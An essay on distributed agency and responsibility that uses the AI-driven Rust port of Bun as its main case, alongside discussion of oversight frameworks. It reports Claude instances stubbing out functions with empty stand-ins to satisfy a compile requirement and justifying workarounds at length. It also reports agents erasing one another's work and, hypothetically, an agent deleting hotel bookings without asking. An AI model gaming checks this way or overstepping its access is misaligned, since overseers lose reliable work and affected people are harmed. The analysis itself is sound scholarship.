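Jarred Sumner created Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes in detail how he supervised agents to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust, which prevents many memory errors automatically. The original had 535,496 lines of code, not counting comments. He thinks the job would have taken three engineers about a year. With around 50 automated workflows, it took eleven days from the start until he merged the new version.

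The workflows ran up to 64 instances at once of Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. In a typical workflow, one instance wrote or repaired code, at least two others saw only the change and looked for reasons it was wrong, and another applied the corrections. The result then had to pass Bun's existing tests, which make over a million checks.

This is Sumner's own account, and he has an interest in it because he works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. But Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files inside his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which is outside evidence that the new version is in use.

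The machines did nearly everything in Rammert's effective dimension, which covers bringing about the change. At their peak they produced about 1,300 lines a minute. Sumner had the servers, gave the instructions and pressed the button that merged the result.

The regulative dimension, monitoring and correcting the work, was split between the code and the process that produced it. The compiler, the tests and other instances of Claude corrected individual lines. One reviewing instance, for example, caught code that would have freed the same memory twice. Sumner couldn't have checked every line himself, because the change added 1,009,272 of them. He read a good deal of the code, but mostly he watched for signs that the process was going wrong and changed the process when he saw them.

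Sumner once asked for all the parts of the program to compile, or translate into a form the computer can run. Some instances replaced the troublesome functions with empty stand-ins, and others wrote long comments to justify their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing instances to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within a few hours. The system's behaviour changed when he made his reasons explicit, which is good evidence that it was then tracking them, but also shows that it had not been tracking them before.

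The intentional dimension stayed largely with Sumner. He chose Rust, decided to convert everything at once, and wanted a faithful translation that his team would recognise. He also decided when the result was good enough to merge, after the tests had passed on all six platforms and he had checked that the tests were really running.

An advocate of distributed agency can point out that Sumner's aim changed during the project. He began with a week-long experiment that he didn't expect to succeed. A few days later, when much of the test suite was passing, he decided to merge the result. The agents' work therefore helped to form the intention that governed the rest of the project. But a man who digs a hole in his garden out of curiosity and strikes water may also decide to build a well, and that goal is still his own. Sumner's employer probably had more influence on his options than the agents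 did, since it gave him a model that was not yet on sale, for work that would have cost about $165,000 at ordinary prices.

Unlike the water, the instances chose some smaller goals themselves. When they filled the program with empty functions, they were pursuing a goal that Sumner had not set and did not want. He had delegated the choice of such goals along with the writing, and he took it back when he noticed the empty functions. On the whole, the project fits Nyholm's description of a supervised collaboration.

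The new version had 19 known regressions, things that used to work and no longer did, and Sumner says his team has fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, the original program carried out a necessary step inside a check. Rust removes the corresponding check from the version that users receive, which removed the step too, but the version that developers use for testing worked perfectly. A person comparing the two programs could easily have missed this because the lines were almost identical. It is hard to say whether 19 is a lot, because nobody has ported Bun by hand for comparison, and there may be other regressions that nobody has found.

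### Deciding in advance

Sumner did much of his oversight before the agents wrote anything. He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate each common pattern, had the result written up as a guide, and tried the procedure on three files before running it on all 1,448. Baum and colleagues recommend this kind of oversight for agents in general. The person in charge should write down what the agent is for, what it may and may not do, which values should guide it when the rules don't cover a case, and when it must stop and ask. Afterwards, that person should inspect what the agent did and revise the instructions.

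The main example is an agent that handles a research leader's email. Over a week it declines several meetings, each for a good reason: the slot is taken, or the request came too late. But students tend to ask at short notice, so most of the people it turns away are students. The research leader would never have approved this pattern, but a stop button would not have helped her, because no single refusal would have given her a reason to press it.

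Instructions given in advance also have limits, as Bun illustrates. About two minutes into the full run, several agents working on the same files began to set aside or wipe out one another's unfinished work. Sumner then forbade the commands that caused this. He was an expert and knew those commands well, but he hadn't thought to forbid them until he saw the result. Baum and colleagues expect such gaps, so they want repeated inspection rather than one perfect set of rules.

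However, inspection also raises the worry about distributed agency again. The research leader will read logs and explanations that the agent itself produced, and if every meeting is listed in these records as clashing with another, she may never think to count the students. She should ask some questions that the logs were not designed to cover, or simply ask a student.

### Where the comparison with a robotic arm fails

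Sumner's agents were not connected to his brain, so Essmann and Mueller's hybrid agency doesn't cover him, although distributed agency in the broader sense might. He wrote instructions and read results, with no decoder trained on his neural activity. There is also no reason to think he experienced the 64 instances of Claude as part of his body.

The robotic arm also needs its user from moment to moment, whereas a coding agent can work for hours while its user is asleep. Between two and three in the morning on 6 May, the agents recorded 306 changes to Bun, and none of them required Sumner to be awake. If acting requires guiding the action while it is happening, as Frankfurt thought, Sumner guided the project but not the writing of most of its code.

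It is harder to deny that a coding agent acts than that a decoder does. A coding agent breaks a task into steps, chooses how to do them and carries them out, so it comes much closer to being able to form plans and act on them. One may still doubt that it has real intentions, but that requires a different argument from the one about decoders.

Stopping the system also has different consequences. Halting a coding agent delays the work, while halting the woman's arm leaves her unable to move. It is often wise to give a second person the power to interrupt software, and that person may be a stranger in another building. But a stranger who could freeze the woman's arm would have a power over her that nobody has over people with working arms. She might accept this for emergencies, but good oversight of a neuroprosthesis has to protect the user's control from other people as well as from the machine.

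The programmer also had time to find mistakes after merging the new version of Bun, because merging did not release it to the public. By contrast, once coffee has spilled on a visitor, it is too late to prevent the harm.

### Who could hide behind distributed agency

Critics worry that describing agency as distributed gives companies an excuse. Suppose an agent deletes a small hotel's bookings for August. When the hotel complains, the software company explains that the deletion resulted from an interaction between the model, the booking system, the hotel's settings and the person who typed the request. The explanation may be true, but the hotel has still lost its bookings, and each contributor the company lists makes its own part appear smaller.

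The opposite view can serve the same purpose. If only people can act, a company can blame the person nearest to the accident. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that people should be responsible only as far as they have the ability and authority to control the outcome. Otherwise, it warns, blame falls on whoever was closest, even if that person had no time to intervene or no power to stop the system. At the company that He and colleagues studied, a reviewer with twice as many pull requests as before might approve one that later causes an outage. Her name is on the approval, but an account that names only her would leave out the executive who set the target and did not provide enough reviewers. An advocate of distributed agency would include him.

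Tesla's defence in the Benavides case, that the driver alone caused the crash, shows that a manufacturer may benefit from treating a human as the only agent. Both theories of agency can therefore be misused to evade responsibility, but in each case the evasion depends on a further assumption. A company that lists the many contributors assumes that responsibility shrinks as their number grows, while a company that blames the reviewer assumes that only the last person to act is responsible. Neither assumption holds for an ordinary theft. If two people carry off a stolen piano, each is guilty of the whole theft, and so is the person who planned it but stayed at home.

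The tracing condition helps against both excuses because it requires someone in the chain to understand the system and be in a position to take responsibility before anything goes wrong. A company can test this by asking its staff separately when an agent needs human approval. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* proposes such interview questions and treats inconsistent answers as evidence that people do not agree on who is responsible for what.

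Baum and colleagues would also hold the person who delegates a task to an agent answerable for what it does, whether or not she was at fault, because she had the chance to take precautions. Being answerable in their sense means owing the people affected an explanation in terms of reasons, which is less than being to blame. Someone would then have to explain to the hotel why an agent with access to its bookings could delete them without asking. The hotel would probably also want compensation, which an explanation does not provide.
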